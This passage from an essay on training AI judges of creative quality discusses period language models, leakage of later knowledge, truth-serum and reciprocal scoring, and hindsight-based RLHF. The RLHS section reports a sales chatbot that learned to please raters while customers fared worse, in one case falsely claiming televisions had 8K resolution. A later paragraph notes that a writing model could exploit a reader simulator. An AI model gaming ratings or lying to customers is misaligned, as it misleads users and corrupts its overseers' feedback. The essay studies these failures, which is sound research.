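2. Make two judges from it. The first learns how reviewers received books when they were new. The second learns how people in 1913 regarded books that were then at least fifty years old.
3. Have both judges rank novels from 1914, which neither has seen.
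4. Compare the rankings with how critics and teachers regarded those novels in 1964.

The first judge is like an ordinary reward model whose raters lived before the First World War. The second is meant to predict the later verdict, using verdicts already reached before that war. If it ranks the novels of 1914 more accurately than the first, a judge can learn something from old verdicts that applies to new work. Researchers could test this now, without waiting until 2051. A similar test for films could take its labels from references made to a film at least 25 years after its release.

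The most informative pairs are those in which reviewers preferred one book in 1914 and critics preferred the other in 1964, since a judge can get many of the rest right by agreeing with the reviewers. There may not be many such pairs, and even with 100 of them, a judge that got 60 right would be only two standard errors above chance. The test also covers a single period, which included two world wars, so researchers would need to repeat it from other starting dates.

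Nobody seems to have published the full test, at least for literature, but two studies each did part of it. *What makes a novel timeless?* compares novels of 1909–1923 that sold well when they were new with novels of the same years that were popular a century later. Models using mostly word-level features told them apart about 70% of the time. But the models learned from later verdicts on books of the same period, so they didn't have to predict across time. Underwood and Sellers, in their study of poetry reviews, trained on one quarter century and tested on others, but they predicted whether periodicals had reviewed a book when it was new rather than the later verdict on it.

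A researcher could combine the two designs with few resources by using a model that only counts words. Such a model isn't pretrained on histories of literature, so it doesn't need a specially built language model underneath. The researcher could train it on novels of 1813–1863, labeled by their standing in 1913, and test it on novels of 1914. The model's judgments would probably be crude, but the experiment would test whether old verdicts help.

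### Keeping later knowledge out

Leakage, which occurs when information from after the cutoff date gets into the test, is harder to prevent with a more capable judge. A modern language model contains a lot of such information. In Moëll's test of DeepSeek R1, for example, the model recognized an essay by George Orwell and classified it as literature instead of journalism, even though its reasoning included a doubt that the excerpt alone deserved so high a rank.

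Asking a modern model to behave as if it were 1913 doesn't solve this. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914, then ran the continuations through a program that estimates when a text was written. The estimates peaked in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. Further training on about 200 old passages made a smaller model more convincing. But when experts tried to pick the real passage out of four, they chose it 56% of the time and the retrained model's version 30% of the time.

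A backtest needs a model without information about which authors later became famous. Newer models imitate old prose much better, but even one that can write perfect prose of 1884 still contains that information about the writers of the time.

Building a model from old text alone is more thorough, but some later text still gets in. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 54 billion tokens (word pieces) of English text dated 1700 to 1913. They first removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. The model could still answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to the way library catalogs date journals, which may give every volume the year the journal began.

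Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, has similar problems. Its cutoff is the end of 1930, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that it has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, shows how much work dating texts can take. A text counts as old if it was composed before 1840, even if it was first printed later. The developers had a language model classify 9,643 books by date. They then dropped any book labeled as old that contained five or more names of later reigns, and deleted individual paragraphs with such names from the books they kept. This should remove many notes by modern editors, but it can't undo people's decisions about which old texts to print and preserve, which are also a kind of later verdict.

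Tests for leakage are also weaker than they look. Luo and colleagues asked their models about 1,744 historical events. One version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated 0.1% of the events after 1913, but only 6.2% of those before 1913. A model that recalls so few of the events it was meant to learn would also fail to recall most of the later events that leaked into its training data. Luo and colleagues add that later social values would be especially hard to detect, and those values are a particular concern in a backtest of taste.

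Modern taste can also get in when developers teach a period model to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and an earlier version of Talkie answered in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built TypewriterLM's sample answers from the words of old documents, but they still had a modern AI judge choose the best ones. A backtest should probably start from the versions without this training.

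### Are period models good enough to judge?

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831–1930, using 866 questions based on 187 texts of the period. Some questions ask for a missing sentence, and others for a passage that a particular kind of writer, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922, might have written.

They scored the models in two ways. The first compares the probability a model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie-1930 came first among the seven open models in the main results. It picked the real answer in 39.5% of the missing-text questions, while a version with the same design trained on web pages managed 18.2%. This is good evidence that old training text matters. Commercial models were left out because these probabilities are hard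 to measure for them.

In the second test, the models wrote their own answers and an AI judge compared these with real ones. The results, out of 100, were very different:

| Model | Missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
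| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Underwood and colleagues scaled most of the writing questions so that real passages average 90, and even the best models score well below that.

A backtest only requires a model to judge work, which seems to be easier than writing it. When modern reasoning models had to choose between a real answer and their own failed one, they chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time. But a period model that scores 22.6 on knowledge and reasoning probably can't follow a difficult novel. TypewriterLM is weaker still on general tests, scoring 43% on easy school science questions compared with Talkie's 56%. For now, the models that could judge a novel well have also learned how it was later received.

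This may change fairly soon. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. However, they stopped at 1930 because later works had not yet entered the public domain in the United States, so a fifty-year test starting then would end in 1980.

### Asking for predictions instead of preferences

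A cheaper approach is to ask raters to predict later judgments, such as which of two stories readers will prefer in 2051. A rater who finds a novel tiresome may still suspect that it will last. But nobody can score the predictions for 25 years, so raters would earn as much for a careless guess as for a careful one. Two methods avoid the wait by scoring each person's answers against other people's.

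The first method comes from *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004). People answer a question and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted.

Suppose 100 critics say whether a strange new novel will last. Thirty say yes and seventy say no, but the typical prediction was that only 15% would say yes. The main part of each critic's score is the logarithm of the actual share giving their answer divided by the predicted share. Critics who said yes get log(30/15), or 0.69, and those who said no get log(70/85), or −0.19. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted. Critics also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

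Prelec shows that honest answers have the highest expected score, even for people who think few others agree with them. This is because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A critic who admires the novel will usually give a higher estimate of how many people admire it than a critic who hates it, so she expects admiration to be more common than the whole group predicts.

Bayesian truth serum would give raters who might otherwise repeat the consensus a reason not to, and MIT's page on the method lists artistic judgments among its current uses. But an honest opinion can still be wrong. The critics who called *Olympia* childish in 1865 probably meant it.

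The second method, reciprocal scoring, puts skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays them more the closer they come to the other team's median forecast (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*). The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully oneself.

Their first study tested this on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases for June 30. Some competed for a prize for accuracy, some competed to match a panel of expert forecasters, and the rest had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the expert-matching group was as accurate as the group competing on accuracy, and both did better than the third group. On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, the expert-matching group did slightly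 worse than the group competing on accuracy.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies, such as a mask mandate, would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams couldn't communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020, recorded that August, was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the number had reached nearly 317,000 by late September.

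### Why agreement isn't foresight

The COVID-19 teams had read similar studies and news, and no part of their bonus depended on how many people died, so they could agree and still be far off. In the toy model of story ratings, two panels that both mark down unfamiliar stories would predict each other's ratings very well, and neither would have a reason to notice the penalty.

Reciprocal scoring can even penalize the critic a developer most wants to hear from. If she thinks a novel has an 80% chance of lasting but expects the other team to say 20%, her best answer is 20%. Karger and colleagues recognize this problem when forecasters have private information, and they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, but an unpopular taste is harder to pass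 on than an article.

The method works better when the people to be predicted know more than the raters do. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants in the first study had a stronger reason to be truthful because they were predicting more skilled forecasters rather than their equals. A developer could likewise have ordinary raters predict the verdict of critics who have read each book three times and argued about it. Those critics could report within months, so the developer could score the predictions against their actual verdict. This would help if later judges differ from early ones because they know the work better, but not if they differ because standards have changed.

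Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that reciprocal scoring would be worth using even if its benefits extended only one to five years ahead, but most of the relevant reversals in judgments of quality took much longer.

AI systems can now make such predictions about as well as skilled people, at least over short periods. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, they had led by 20 points. This is fast progress, but 25 years is about 75 times as long as the summer round. Being good at predicting events a few months ahead may also have little to do with being good at predicting which novels people will love.

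Period models allow rare tests over longer horizons. Levine and colleagues used Talkie-1930 to measure the surprisal, or improbability, of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprisal rises after the model's cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. It also depends on how ordinary the wording is, so a low score isn't a forecast. Still, the same approach could show how quickly a judge's accuracy about reputations declines with each decade.

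### Judging after simulated consequences

If early raters make mistakes because they can't see the consequences, a developer could show them some. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collect ratings only after the rater has seen a simulated outcome.

In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer learns about the features only by asking. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot when the conversation ends. Under simulated hindsight, she rates it after deciding whether to buy something and finding out whether it meets her requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. During training, a large language model played both the customer and the judge.

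Liang and colleagues also scored how well the customer really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

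They then had 200 people try chatbots trained in each way:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer really did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary testing would have missed the problem because, as the first row shows, people liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

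The method works because it removes the reward for making customers too hopeful. A chatbot can lead a customer to expect a wonderful television, but the simulated outcome depends on the television she buys, not on what the chatbot said about it. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulation contains errors, as long as the errors don't depend on the chatbot's words.

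A novel doesn't meet that condition. A simulator of readers in 2051 has to read the novel, which is the writing model's own output, so the writing model could learn to exploit the simulator's weaknesses, as it can with any reward model. The shopping experiment also had a table of right answers, which doesn't exist for literary reputations. A simulated critic's verdict from 2051 would be a guess based on text from 2026 or earlier.

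The approach looks more useful for science and policy. An AI agent could run a small version of a proposed experiment before reviewers score the idea, so that they have a result to judge. In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, seeing results changed reviewers' opinions considerably. Raters could also see a surrogate index's estimate of a policy's long-term effect before judging the policy. Liang and colleagues warn that long chains of consequences will need more sophisticated simulation than theirs.

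### Keeping options open

A developer who doubts every forecast of the later verdict can hedge by making sure that unusual work survives. One way is to **reward variety**, for example by giving a story extra credit for being unlike the other stories a model has written for the same prompt. Nonsense could earn this credit too, so a sensible rule would first reject stories that raters find clearly bad and reward variety only among the rest. Reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment were better at spotting poor papers than at ranking good ones, which gives this approach some support.

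Another way is to compare each story only with others that are about as unfamiliar. In the toy model with unlimited raters, keeping the top 1% of all stories by rating gives a mean quality of 2.38. If the developer instead groups stories by unfamiliarity and keeps the top 1% of each group, the mean rises to 2.67, as high as if later judges had chosen. Raters penalize the stories within a group about equally, so they rank them correctly. The very strange story with a quality of 3, which was never kept before, is now kept. The developer needs a measure of unfamiliarity but doesn't have to know how heavily raters penalize it.

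The grouping works this well only because the toy model assumes that unfamiliar stories are as good on average as familiar ones. If later judges also valued the strangest group one point less, the stories chosen from it would average 1.67, and the developer would be giving up better stories to include them. The grouping protects against raters' prejudice, but it also ignores raters when they are right that a group is worse.

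Developers could also **model disagreement** instead of averaging the ratings. A reward model that predicts the full distribution of ratings can distinguish a story that divides readers from one that everyone finds ordinary, and it could give some credit for a large share of very high ratings. However, people also disagree about work that is offensive or merely confusing, and a generator could learn to write divisive stories to earn that credit. The method would also miss work that almost everyone dislikes at first.

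In *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, Jun Li proposes another hedge, "constraint injection", in which a person sets the constraints. A designer might ask for furniture that one person can build from a single sheet of plywood without screws, instead of furniture in the Bauhaus style. This could lead a model to a new design, and the designer can check whether the furniture stands up. Li presents the idea as a design principle, not a tested method. A simple way to test it would be to give the same model both kinds of request and have designers compare the results without knowing which request produced each one.

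All these hedges have a downside, because most unconventional work doesn't last. In van Raan's physics data, only about one neglected paper in 2,700 later attracted regular citations. An expert who spent an hour on each neglected paper would need, on average, more than a year of full-time work to come across one of these, and might not recognize it.

Keeping odd pictures in a training set costs very little money, but it makes little sense to fill a bookseller's front page with stories that raters disliked, because readers' attention is limited. A developer could also save a random sample of low-scoring outputs and the raters' choices. Judges in 2051 could then read the rejected stories alongside the accepted ones, and researchers could estimate how much good work the first raters had turned down.
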